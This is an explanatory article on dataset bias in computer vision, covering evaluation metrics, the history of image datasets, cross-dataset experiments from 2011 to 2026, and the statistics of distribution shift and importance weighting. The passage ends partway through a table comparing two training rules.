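# Dataset bias in computer vision: why accuracy drops when a model is tested on a different dataset

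## Image datasets and what a test score means

Dataset bias in computer vision is a systematic difference between the images and labels in a dataset and the visual world the dataset is meant to represent. It usually shows up when a program recognises objects well in photographs from one dataset but much less well in photographs of the same kinds of object from another. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) measured this loss across six datasets then in active use and found that the score for cars fell by about half. Researchers compare vision systems largely by their scores on such datasets, so it matters what those scores measure.

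### From labelled photographs to a score

In a labelled image dataset, each image is paired with the answer a program should give. Suppose a developer wants a program that tells cats from dogs. She gathers 1,000 photographs of pets, labels each one "cat" or "dog", and shuffles them. She uses 800 as the training set. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program, or model, until its answers match these labels as closely as possible. She holds out the other 200 as the test set. The model was not trained on these images, so it cannot have memorised their labels. If it labels 183 of the 200 correctly, its accuracy (the share of test images with the right answer) is 91.5%.

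How well that 91.5% predicts the model's accuracy on other photographs depends on where they come from. Let A be the probability that the model correctly labels a new photograph drawn, with its label, at random from some probability distribution P. If the test images are also random draws from P, the share of *n* test images labeled correctly has expected value A and standard error √(A(1 − A)/*n*), which is about 2 percentage points here. A test set a hundred times larger would reduce the standard error to 0.2 points.

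This reasoning holds only if the model is finished before anyone looks at its test score. In 2005 the organisers of PASCAL VOC, an annual object-recognition contest, released the test labels. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes how some entrants tried many settings on the test set and reported only the best one. For the 2007 contest the organisers withheld the labels until the contest ended.

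The reasoning also holds only if future photographs come from P, and collecting more test images from P doesn't check whether they will. Suppose 180 of the developer's 200 test photographs show pets indoors. The model is right on 95% of the indoor ones (171) and 60% of the outdoor ones (12 of 20), for a total of 183, or 91.5%. An animal charity then runs the model on 200 of its own photographs, 140 of them taken outdoors. At the same success rates, the model gets 57 of the 60 indoor pictures and 84 of the 140 outdoor ones right, for a total of 141, or 70.5%. Both scores are valid accuracies for the same model, measured on different distributions.

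Researchers call the developer's photographs the source and the charity's photographs the target. The cross-dataset drop is the accuracy on held-out source images minus the accuracy on target images. In this example, the source and target differ only in which images occur, but datasets can also differ in how common each class is and in which label counts as correct.

The drop from 91.5% to 70.5% is 21 percentage points, or 23 per cent of the starting value. Papers use both measures, and the difference is substantial when scores are low. A "20% drop" from a score of 30% leaves 10% if it means percentage points, but 24% if it means a fraction of the starting value.

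### Average precision, AUC and features

Accuracy is a poor measure when most images do not contain the object. Of the 4,952 test images in the 2007 PASCAL contest, 97 contain a sheep, so a program that always answered "no sheep" would be right 98% of the time. Many of the images contain several kinds of object, so they have no single correct class. Everingham and colleagues therefore treated each class as a separate question and asked entrants for a confidence level for every image instead of a yes or no.

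Sort the images by that confidence, highest first, and read down the list. At any depth, precision is the share of images so far that do contain the object, and recall is the share of all the object's images that have turned up so far. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision over different levels of recall. The 2007 contest used eleven levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and took, at each one, the best precision *p* available at that recall or any higher recall:

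AP = (1/11) · Σ over *r* of max { *p*(*r′*) : *r′* ≥ *r* }

If a ranking of five images has cars in first and fourth place, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5 after the first image. After the fourth, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. The six recall levels up to 0.5 each contribute 1 and the five above 0.5 each contribute 0.5, so AP is 8.5/11, or about 0.77. Papers usually write this as 77.

The mean of AP over all classes, called mAP, can hide large differences between classes. The strongest classification entry of 2007 had a mAP of about 59 over the twenty classes, but its AP ranged from 33 for bottles to 86 for people. Researchers also use AP for detection, the task of drawing a box around each object. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotator's box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

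AP depends on how common the object is in the test images. Random guessing scored 43 for people and 4 for bottles in the 2007 contest, because about two in five test images contain a person and about one in 23 contains a bottle. The same model can therefore get a lower AP on a second dataset just because the object is rarer there.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not have this problem. The curve plots the share of object images that the model accepts against the share of other images that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold for acceptance loosens. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the object gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen image without it. In the five-image example, the car image gets the higher confidence in four of the six pairings, so AUC is 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.5. The PASCAL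 organisers used AUC for classification in 2006 and then stopped using it, partly because many entries already scored above 95% and it hardly distinguished them.

A neural network converts an image's pixels into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and computes its answer from that list. The list describes the image and is called a learned feature, or embedding. Images that the network treats as similar get similar lists, and a simple classifier can work from the lists alone. The classifiers that Torralba and Efros tested in 2011 instead used descriptions that researchers had designed by hand, such as counts of edge directions in each patch of the image.

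### How the datasets came about

Torralba and Efros describe the history of vision datasets as a series of reactions, with each new collection correcting what its makers disliked in earlier ones. COIL-100, documented in a 1996 Columbia University technical report, contains photographs of a hundred household objects on a black background. It was a reaction against work that relied on geometric models of simple objects, and it included things with printed surfaces, such as medicine bottles. The catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow lists an object number and a viewing angle as the labels for each picture. Next came collections of professional stock photographs, which had real backgrounds. The makers of Caltech-101 used pictures from the internet instead of professional ones. They searched Google for 101 kinds of object and cleaned the results by hand.

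Caltech-101 became the standard test for recognising many categories. In 2006, Ponce, Berg and colleagues used it as the main example in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, an early warning about dataset bias. The paper included an image that Torralba had made by averaging all the pictures in each of 100 Caltech classes. If the objects had varied much in position and pose, each average would have been a nearly even blur. Many of the objects were still easy to recognise because they sat in the centre of the frame, in a stereotyped pose, with little or nothing around them. An algorithm that could not handle changes in size or rotation might do well on these pictures and fail on less restricted ones.

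Scores on Caltech-101 rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. Ponce and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress in recognising objects, because the three best methods modelled object categories in entirely different ways but scored almost the same. Researchers had also had years to tune their settings to this one public dataset.

The 2005 PASCAL contest, described in the same chapter, came close to a cross-dataset test. It had two test sets. The organisers drew one at random from the same pool as the training images and assembled the other from new sources, including Google image search and local photographs. Entrants did worse on the images from new sources. The drop can't be attributed to the new sources alone, because the organisers had also wanted those images to be harder, with more clutter and more variation in scale and pose. But an experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues,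 which the chapter summarises, suggests that one difference was how well the background predicted the category. They trained a classifier on the background alone. The background was often enough to identify the category in the same-pool images, but it was much less useful in the new-source images, where the classifier was close to chance for bicycles.

LabelMe was partly a reaction against datasets whose images show a single centred object. Its images show whole scenes, and volunteers use a web browser to outline whatever they like and name it in their own words. This makes the images good for training but awkward for testing, because a program that finds a car nobody has outlined appears to have raised a false alarm. The PASCAL organisers wanted stricter testing. For their 2007 dataset, they took all the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, brought the annotators together at the University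 of Leeds with written guidelines, and had an organiser check every annotation.

A dataset of twenty classes and about ten thousand images was still very small. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to verify them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that used a subset of 1,000 categories. Unless a paper specifies otherwise, "ImageNet accuracy" normally means accuracy on this subset.

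Soon after neural networks became the dominant method in 2012, researchers found that features learned on ImageNet were useful for other tasks (Liu and He, 2024, *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*). The purpose of the datasets then changed, as it became normal to train a network on one large dataset first (pre-training) and adapt it afterwards. YFCC, LAION and DataComp are large collections used for pre-training. LAION and DataComp both draw on Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web, and pair each image with text instead of a category label.

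| Dataset | Source of the images | Size | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | Objects on a turntable in a laboratory | 7,200 images of 100 objects | Object and angle, known from the set-up |
| Caltech-101 | Google image search | 9,146 images, 101 categories | Researchers cleaned the search results by hand |
| LabelMe (in 2006) | Researchers' own collections | 6,000 images, over 36,000 labelled objects | Volunteers outline objects and name them freely |
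| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Flickr keyword searches | 9,963 images, 20 classes | Trained annotators in one place, with written rules |
| ImageNet (in 2014) | Flickr and other search engines | 14,197,122 images, 21,841 categories | Crowd workers verify candidates for each category |
| YFCC | Flickr | 100 million images | No category labels; users' own titles and tags |
| LAION | Common Crawl | 2 billion image–text pairs | Text from the web |
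| DataComp | Common Crawl | 1 billion image–text pairs | Text from the web |

### What a dataset stands for

Whether a drop in accuracy on another dataset is a fault depends on what the original dataset is for. Torralba and Efros write that in machine learning the dataset is the world, while a vision dataset is supposed to represent the world. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, can illustrate the machine-learning case. If the task is only to sort these digits, the held-out score fully measures success, and digits from another source are a different task. The pictures of chairs in Caltech-101 are meant to represent chairs in general, so if a model trained on them fails to recognize chairs elsewhere, there is a problem with the dataset, the learning method or both. Torralba and Efros complained that vision datasets had become closed worlds, with researchers competing on each one for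 its own sake.

Liu and He place the shift in the other direction after 2012, when researchers began to treat ImageNet as a stand-in for the visual world as well as a task of its own. Many later datasets have no official test set because nobody built them for a contest. This arguably makes their coverage more important, since any oddity in a pre-training dataset can pass into every model that starts from features learned from it.

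"Representative" also means little without a specified observer and task. Torralba and Efros point out that a person wandering about sees a very different world from a bird. They settled on the places people typically encounter, and the task of detecting the objects that commonly occur there. Even with that definition, nobody can measure a dataset's bias directly, because the visual world would have to be represented by another dataset, which might have biases of its own. Testing a model across several datasets is an indirect check, and it can miss any bias that all of them share.

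A dataset can represent its source well in some respects and poorly in others, as the 2007 PASCAL images show. Everingham and colleagues considered them representative of Flickr in the size and position of objects. They did not claim this for how often each class appears, because towards the end of annotation they had told annotators to discard every image without one of the scarcer classes, such as sheep. The collection is therefore a bad guide to how many Flickr photographs contain sheep, although it gives a reasonable idea of where a sheep tends to appear in one.

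In public debate, "bias" usually refers to stereotypes and the unfair treatment of social groups, which is a different sense from the one used here. Liu and He illustrate the difference with a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. The two senses overlap when a dataset has so few images of a group of people or a region that models make measurably more errors on images of that group or region.

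## Training on one dataset and testing on another

In 2011, Torralba and Efros tested how well an ordinary object recogniser works on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Almost no published paper had reported such a test at the time. They chose six datasets that had some labelled objects in common: PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101, LabelMe, SUN09 (a large collection of scenes from the web) and MSRC (photographs from Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge). They used cars and people for the experiment because both appear in all six.

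### The 2011 experiment

Torralba and Efros tested two tasks, classification (ranking whole images) and detection (ranking boxes cut out of images), using standard methods of the period. For classification, a program cut each image into small patches, matched each patch to the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary of typical patches, and counted how often each entry appeared. For detection, it divided each box into a grid and counted the edge directions in each cell. A support vector machine, a learning algorithm that looks for the boundary separating two classes by the widest margin, then used these counts to learn to tell the object from everything else.

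Torralba and Efros trained each classification model on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without it, then tested it on 50 images with the object and 1,000 without. They trained each detector on 100 boxes with the object and 1,000 without it, then tested it on 10 boxes with the object and 20,000 without. Some datasets were too small to allow more. Because the numbers were the same for every dataset, a low score on one of them can't be due to a smaller training set or a rarer object. A random ranking would have an AP of about 5 in classification and close to 0 in detection. They ran each test 20 times and averaged the results.

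Six models tested on six datasets give 36 scores for each object and task. These are the APs for classifying cars, with each dataset's native model (the one trained on that dataset's own images) in bold:

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
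| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** |

The six bold scores average 53.4 and the other thirty average 27.5, a loss of 25.9 points or 48%. Torralba and Efros remark that a fall of this size would take the winner of the PASCAL contest to somewhere near the bottom. The other three tests gave similar results. The mean AP fell from 43.7 to 23.4 for classifying people, from 72.4 to 44.8 for detecting cars and from 71.1 to 45.6 for detecting people. (The paper's table gives the drop for detecting cars as 48%, but its own averages make it 38%.)

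Results vary widely around these averages. The Caltech-101 model is almost perfect on its own cars but scores 7.5 on those in SUN09, barely better than chance. But SUN09 is hard for every model, including its own, which scores only 28.2. By contrast, the ImageNet model scores slightly higher on PASCAL cars than the PASCAL model does.

That last result is probably noise. Finding one more or one fewer car changes recall by 2 points in a test with 50 cars, and a single detection changes it by 10 points in a detection test with 10 positives. Averaging 20 runs reduces the noise, but the paper gives no standard errors, so differences of a point or two between cells mean little. The overall pattern is much more reliable, since 29 of the 30 imported car classifiers score below the native one.

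### Two ways of computing the drop

Torralba and Efros summarise each row of the table with a "percent drop". They subtract the model's mean score on the other five datasets from its score on its own, then divide by its score on its own. This gives very odd results for some rows. The ImageNet model for classifying people has an AP of 20.7 on ImageNet and a mean AP of 33.9 on the other datasets, so its "drop" is −63%, which taken literally means it recognises people much better in other datasets than in its own.

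The model looks good abroad because two of its five targets are easy. A comparison with the native model on each target shows this:

| Test set | ImageNet model, people | Native model, people |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| LabelMe | 11.1 | 26.6 |
| PASCAL | 11.8 | 20.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 76.7 | 99.6 |
| MSRC | 61.0 | 78.4 |
| Mean | 33.9 | 48.3 |

The ImageNet model loses to the native model on every one of them, by 14.4 points on average.

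The two calculations are related by simple algebra. Write A(*i*, *j*) for the score of a model trained on dataset *i* and tested on dataset *j*. Then

A(*i*, *i*) − A(*i*, *j*) = [A(*i*, *i*) − A(*j*, *j*)] + [A(*j*, *j*) − A(*i*, *j*)]

The left side is the cross-dataset drop, the difference between one model's scores on two test sets. The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two datasets when each has its own model. The second bracket is how far the imported model falls short of the native model on the same test set. For the ImageNet model and people, the averages are 20.7 − 33.9 = (20.7 − 48.3) + (48.3 − 33.9), or −13.2 = −27.6 + 14.4. The drop is negative despite the shortfall of 14.4 because the difference in difficulty is larger.

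Percent drop can also exaggerate how badly a model generalises. On the four datasets that neither car classifier trained on, the Caltech-101 model averages 28.5 and the PASCAL model 29.7, yet their percent drops are 73% and 7%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the models' scores on their own datasets, 96.9 for Caltech-101 and 35.2 for PASCAL. The car detectors differ much more on the same four datasets, where the Caltech-101 model averages about 25 and the PASCAL model about 61. Torralba and Efros concluded that Caltech-101 showed virtually no generalisation and should have been retired long before. Their detection results support this much better than their classification results do.

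Differences in difficulty between the datasets do not affect the overall drop from 53.4 to 27.5, because they cancel when every dataset serves equally often as source and as target. But they can distort the result when someone reads a single row or, as many papers do, reports a single pair of datasets.

The native comparison requires enough labelled target images to train a second model, which a developer importing a model often doesn't have. A native model can also learn the oddities of its own dataset, so part of its advantage may come from cues that would be useless on any other dataset.

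### What an image from another dataset is worth

Torralba and Efros also expressed the shortfall as a quantity of data. They trained car detectors on increasing numbers of examples and asked how many imported examples it takes to match a given number of native ones. If AP*ᵢⱼ*(*n*) is the score on dataset *j* after training on *n* examples from dataset *i*, the sample value α is the number that satisfies

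AP*ⱼⱼ*(*n*) = AP*ᵢⱼ*(*n*/α)

An α of 0.5 would mean that two imported examples do the work of one native example.

A single number can describe the exchange rate α only if α is the same at every training set size *n*. In their plots, the error 1 − AP fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sign of levelling off. If the native error is *c*·*n*^(−*b*) and the imported error is *d*·*n*^(−*b*), the two lines are parallel and α = (*c*/*d*)^(1/*b*) at every *n*. If the imported line is less steep, α shrinks as the training set grows.

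For LabelMe cars tested on PASCAL, α was 0.26. The PASCAL 2007 dataset has about 1,250 car examples, and Torralba and Efros estimated how many LabelMe examples it would take to raise the detector's AP by perhaps 10 points. Performance rises only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so they allowed for ten times as many PASCAL examples, or 12,500. Dividing by 0.26 gives about 48,000 LabelMe examples, which they round to 50,000. This rough estimate assumes that the two lines stay straight and parallel that far out. They also checked whether examples from another dataset might be worth more when added to native ones than when used alone, but their value quickly converged to the same figure.

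The relative value of examples from two datasets depends on which dataset is used for testing. One SUN09 car was worth 0.91 of a LabelMe car when tested on LabelMe, but one LabelMe car was worth only 0.41 of a SUN09 car on SUN09. A PASCAL car was worth 0.88 of an ImageNet car on ImageNet, while an ImageNet car was worth 0.40 of a PASCAL car on PASCAL. Cars from any other single dataset were worth nothing on Caltech-101. Every value between different datasets was below 1, though Torralba and Efros point out that no theory requires this. A sufficiently varied dataset could supply examples worth more than the test dataset's own. They judged training on these datasets for real applications to be "better than nothing, but not by much".

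### Does a better description of the image help?

Torralba and Efros did not think poor algorithms could fully explain the drop in accuracy. They took that explanation seriously, because people learn to see in restricted surroundings and still cope elsewhere. But if a dataset's only cars are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will conclude that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

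Researchers could soon test this with neural networks. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) compared hand-designed patch descriptions with DeCAF features, which are the 4,096 numbers in a late layer of the kind of network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Some researchers had suggested that such features had largely solved the problem of moving between datasets.

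Their images came from a collection of twelve existing datasets whose classes Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo (2014) had matched in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*. The matching was difficult because the same class name can refer to different objects, and any mismatch that is missed counts as the model's error. "Bat" means the animal in most of the datasets but sports equipment in SUN (the scene collection that SUN09 belongs to), and "saddle" means a horse's saddle in one dataset and a bicycle seat in another.

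The new features sometimes worked very well for cars. One of the datasets, ETH80, consists of toys photographed against a blue background. Switching from the hand-designed descriptions to DeCAF raised the AP of a model trained on these toy cars from about 25 to 90.9 on MSRC's photographs of real cars. When the model was trained on MSRC and tested on ETH80, the AP rose from 9.7 to 93.8. For cows, the same change did almost nothing. The model trained on toy cows scored 5.3 on the real cows in MSRC, where the native model scored 97.7. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that cows are harder because they are not rigid and vary more in appearance.

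The test images without cows also affected the scores. When the researchers retested a model trained on MSRC cows, using cow-free images from MSRC instead of from the target dataset, its mean AP on the other three datasets rose from 21 to 57. Much of its low score had therefore come from failing to reject unfamiliar images of other things, rather than from failing to recognise cows. The toy-cow model's score only rose from 7 to 10, so that model had not learned what a cow looks like.

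With DeCAF features, the native PASCAL model scored 14.5 on PASCAL cars, lower than both the toy-car model (31.0) and the MSRC model (43.6). Tommasi and colleagues attribute this to PASCAL images often showing several objects. An image they used as an example of "person", and therefore of "not car", could still contain a car, which confuses both training and testing. A native model's score is therefore a reliable baseline only if the model's own dataset is labeled accurately.

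A second experiment removed the difference in negative images by using the same 40 classes from ImageNet, SUN and Caltech-256 (a larger successor to Caltech-101). Each model trained on 15 images per class and had to choose which of the 40 classes an image belonged to.

| Model and test | Hand-designed descriptions | DeCAF features |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 model on Caltech-256 | 25.2% | 73.2% |
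| Caltech-256 model on SUN | 9.4% | 20.2% |
| Native SUN model on SUN | 13.6% | 30.1% |

With DeCAF features, the Caltech-256 model scores 53 points lower on SUN than on Caltech-256. By the algebra above, 43 of those points reflect how much harder SUN is, and only 10 are a shortfall against the native model. That shortfall is 33% of the native model's score, close to the 31% with the old features. DeCAF still made the Caltech-256 model much more useful on SUN, where its score of 20.2% is higher than even the native model's score with the old features.

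Whether dataset bias got better or worse here depends on the formula. The Caltech-256 model's percent drop, averaged over its two targets, fell from 51.5% to 47.9%. Tommasi and colleagues objected to this measure because it ignores the starting level: a 75% drop means something different from 100 than from 25. They proposed another:

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Mean Others)/100))

Self is the model's test score on the dataset it was trained on, and Mean Others is its mean score on the other datasets, both in percentage points. A value above 0.5 indicates bias. The Caltech-256 model got worse on this measure, going from 0.53 to 0.58.

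CD always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, because two scores between 0 and 100 can differ by at most 100 points. It therefore never gets close to 1, where the paper describes the bias as more significant. CD is the difference in points on another scale, so it ranks results in the same order as plain subtraction. Like the percent drop, it compares one model on different test sets, so it mixes difficulty and shortfall.

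### Web-scale collections

Liu and He repeated the test on six collections far larger than any of these: YFCC, DataComp, LAION, ImageNet, CC (12 million image–text pairs from the web) and WIT (11.5 million from Wikipedia). The collections share no set of labels, so there was no common recognition task to test.

They used a surrogate task instead, called contrastive learning. The network receives two altered copies of the same image, for example with different crops and colours, and must match them to each other among the copies of many other images. Its loss is lower when it picks out the right match more confidently. These are the losses on held-out images, where lower is better:

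| Trained on | YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | **1.761** | 2.202 | 2.668 | 2.083 | 2.764 | 2.026 |
| CC | 1.971 | **1.759** | 1.885 | 2.012 | 1.874 | 1.970 |
| DataComp | 2.216 | 1.891 | **1.772** | 2.161 | 1.801 | 2.023 |
| WIT | 1.969 | 2.059 | 2.238 | **1.742** | 2.288 | 2.004 |
| LAION | 2.332 | 1.902 | 1.787 | 2.236 | **1.779** | 2.097 |
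| ImageNet | 1.941 | 2.077 | 2.040 | 2.157 | 2.233 | **1.742** |
| Combined | 1.940 | 1.841 | 1.822 | 1.915 | 1.847 | 1.860 |

On every test set, the model trained on the same dataset is the most accurate, but its lead over the other models varies a lot. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, and a model trained on one is nearly as accurate on the other as that dataset's own model. The YFCC model, trained only on Flickr photographs, is the least accurate on both.

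The last row shows a model trained on the same total number of images, a sixth of them from each collection. It has the lowest average loss, 1.871, and Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce bias. But the mixture contains images from every target, so this model is never tested on an unfamiliar dataset. Its loss is also higher than the native model's in all six columns. On DataComp it is higher than the LAION model's, and on LAION it is higher than the DataComp model's. The result supports mixing datasets to train a single model for several known sources, but it doesn't show that such a model would do well on a seventh dataset.

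A more basic limit is that nobody can convert these losses into recognition accuracy. A network could be worse at matching altered copies of web images and still recognise cars in them equally well. The size of the gap also depends on the surrogate task. When Liu and He switched to masked autoencoding, in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image, the native models still had the lowest losses, but by very little. On YFCC, all six losses were between 0.419 and 0.429, and on DataComp the LAION model tied with the native one.

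### Train–test comparisons from 2026

Recent studies with real labels still find large drops. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of detector on each of four datasets and tested each detector on all four. COCO and Objects365 contain everyday scenes, while Cityscapes and BDD100K contain views from a car. The score was mAP averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which is stricter than the PASCAL rule.

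The paper's text and the header of its main table give different axes for the training set, so the direction of each individual transfer is unclear, but the averages are the same either way. The detectors averaged 0.319 on their own datasets and 0.125 on the others. The comparison is a little uneven because the cross-dataset tests counted only the classes that both datasets share. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to correct for datasets using different names for the same thing by converting each predicted label to the most similar label in the target's vocabulary. This raised the cross-dataset average only to 0.148, so naming differences seem to explain a small part of the loss.

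*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of vehicles seen by traffic cameras in Bengaluru. Detectors trained on UA-DETRAC, a dataset from highway cameras in China, reached an mAP of 33.6% on the Bengaluru images, compared with 83.8% for detectors trained on images from the Bengaluru dataset. UA-DETRAC doesn't include some of Bengaluru's vehicles, such as auto-rickshaws, but Sharma and colleagues report that the gap persists when they allow for this.

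The people who built the new dataset also ran this test, and a large gap helps justify their work. Familiar views may also have helped the native models, because their training and test images come from the same network of cameras. Even so, these two factors seem unlikely to explain the whole 50-point gap.

Sharma and colleagues also found that a source can closely resemble the target and still be a poor training set. On a separate set of expert-labelled Bengaluru images, the best detector trained on TrafficCAM, a dataset of Indian traffic-camera footage, reached 39%, while the best one trained on an Indian dataset filmed from moving cars reached 46%, despite the very different viewpoint. They attribute TrafficCAM's lower score to its small size and narrow range of camera views.

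Medical imaging provides a smaller but more carefully measured example. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five types of neural network to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. They trained each type on each of three public datasets with three random seeds, for a total of 45 networks. The mean AUC was 0.913 on held-out images from the same dataset and 0.702 on the other two datasets. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 0.211 is wide (0.135 to 0.286) because it is based on only three repetitions.

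A clinic needs a good ranking of images and also a threshold score above which it refers the patient. Rahman and colleagues set their threshold on images from the source dataset. On the other datasets, the share of glaucoma images that the networks flagged fell from 83% to 73%, and the share of healthy images that they wrongly flagged rose from 13% to 49%.

Rahman and colleagues also tested the networks on a fourth dataset, G1020, where the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing. This was the largest cross-dataset drop in the study, but the change of dataset can't be the whole explanation, because the same networks were also close to chance when trained on G1020 itself.

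## The statistics of a non-representative sample

Accuracy can drop on a different dataset because the images differ, the labels differ, or both, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. Understanding how a dataset comes to differ from the world helps separate these causes.

### How selection changes the distribution

Let *x* be an image, *y* its label, and *p*(*x*, *y*) the probability of coming across that pair in the visual world. The builders of a dataset keep some images and pass over the rest, so what they publish is a sample from *p*(*x*, *y* | selected). Bayes' rule relates the two distributions:

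*p*(*x*, *y* | selected) = *p*(*x*, *y*) · *p*(selected | *x*, *y*) / *p*(selected)

The distribution of images in a dataset matches the distribution in the population they were drawn from only if every image has the same chance of being included, whatever it shows. Any distortion doesn't depend on the number of images, so collecting more by the same rule gives a more precise estimate of the same distorted distribution.

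Suppose 40% of the world's pet photographs show an animal in the kind of view that collectors like, and 60% show it some other way. A collector keeps 27% of the first kind and 2% of the second. These are 10.8% and 1.2% of all the photographs, so the first kind makes up 90% of the dataset and the second 10%. We call them common and rare views, based on how often they occur in the dataset.

The source dataset for the earlier cat-and-dog model had this same 90/10 mix. The model was right on 95% of the common indoor views and 60% of the rare outdoor ones, so it scored 91.5%. On a target with the world's proportions, its accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%. This is a drop of 17.5 points, even though neither the model nor any label has changed.

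### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of images and labels factorises in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (which statisticians call covariates), *p*(*x*), changes, but *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The pet example is a covariate shift because the target has more rare views, but a photograph of a cat would be labeled "cat" in either dataset. Selection produces a covariate shift whenever it depends on the image alone, because *p*(selected | *x*) then cancels out of *p*(*y* | *x*, selected).

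In a label shift, *p*(*y*) changes and *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a shelter uses it where 90% of the animals are cats, photographed in the same way. The best answer for an unclear picture can change. If a certain dark blur is twice as likely to appear in a dog photograph as in a cat photograph, the probability that it shows a dog is about 67% in the source. In the shelter, the probability is (0.1 × 2)/(0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18%.

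In a concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes because the labelling rule changes. Tommasi and colleagues found that ImageNet has a single class for tennis shoes and sneakers, while Caltech-256 has a class for each, so calling a tennis shoe a sneaker is correct in ImageNet but wrong in Caltech-256. When every image has one indisputable label, selection can't cause a concept shift, because discarding images doesn't change the labels of the rest.

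Most of the theory assumes pure covariate shift, which is the easiest case to analyse. Tommasi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether this assumption is realistic for image datasets.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, source images can in principle reveal a model's error on the target. Write *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ for the source and target distributions, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk *R*ₜ is the expected loss on the target. Multiplying and dividing by *p*ₛ(*x*) turns it into an average over the source:

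*R*ₜ = Σ *p*ₜ(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) ℓ = Σ *p*ₛ(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(*x*) ℓ, where *w*(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*)/*p*ₛ(*x*)

Each source image counts *w*(*x*) times, which is why statisticians call the method importance weighting. In the pet example, a common view has weight 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and a rare view has weight 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted source error is 0.9 × 0.44 × 5% + 0.1 × 6 × 40% = 26%, the same as the error on the target. The developer can calculate this without any target labels. She can also use the weights in training, by choosing the model with the lowest weighted error.

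The weight for a source image depends on its probability in the source and target datasets, and these probabilities are unknown. The usual solution is to train a classifier to tell unlabelled source images from an equal number of unlabelled target images. If the classifier estimates that *x* comes from the target with probability π(*x*), the weight is π(*x*)/(1 − π(*x*)). For example, if a view makes up 10% of source images and 60% of target images, π is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.857, which gives a weight of 6.

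Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, state that this derivation requires anything that can occur in the target to have some probability of occurring in the source. Suppose the collector had kept no rare views at all. Every source image would be a common view with weight 0.4, and the weighted error would be 0.4 × 5% = 2%. The true error would still be 26%, but the weighted sum would omit the rare views that make up 60% of the target, and nothing in the result would reveal the omission. This is a real risk when images are selected, because nothing guarantees that every part of the world gets into the dataset.

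Weighting is also unreliable when the source contains rare views but very few of them. With *n* source images, the variance of the weighted error is

(E[*w*² ℓ²] − *R*ₜ²)/*n*

where the expectation is over the source. Because the weights enter as squares, a few large ones can dominate. With 1,000 source images, the standard error in the pet example is 3.7 percentage points, against 1.4 for 1,000 labelled target images. If rare views made up only 1% of the source, each would have a weight of 60 and the standard error would be 12 points, since the estimate would depend mostly on about ten photographs.

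*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with a compromise, which is to use *w*(*x*)^λ as the weight, with λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 0 leaves the source as it is, and a λ of 1 applies the full weights. In the pet example, with λ = ½ and the weights rescaled to average 1, the estimated error is 15%, between the source's 8.5% and the target's 26%. This estimate is steadier than the fully weighted one but too low for the target. Capping the largest weights involves a similar trade-off, and Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can make a weighted model converge faster.

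### When more source data does not help

Weights can also change which model training selects. Suppose a learning algorithm must choose between two rules, A and B:

| Rule | Common views | Rare views | Source (90/10) | Target (40/60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
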